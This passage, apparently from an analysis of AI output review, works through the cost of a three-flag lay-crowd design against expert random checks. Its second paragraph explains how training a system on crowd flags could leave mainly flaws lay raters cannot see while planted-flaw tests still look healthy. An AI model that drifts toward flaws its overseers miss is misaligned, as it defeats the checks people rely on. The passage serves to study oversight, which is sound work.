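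Suppose a better model makes only 100 flawed outputs a month: 20 plain, 30 subtle and 50 invisible to lay raters. The three-flag design would catch about 43 of them for $81,400. Each flaw caught would cost about $1,900, up from about $620, and the crowd would catch only about twice as many flaws as experts checking random outputs for the same money. If all the flaws were invisible to lay raters, the crowd would add almost nothing, and the company should spend the money on experts.

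The company could make that day come sooner by training the system on the crowd's flags, because many of the remaining flaws would then be ones that lay raters don't notice. The raters would still catch the planted flaws as often as before, so the crowd would seem to be working well, and only the experts' random checks would reveal the problem.
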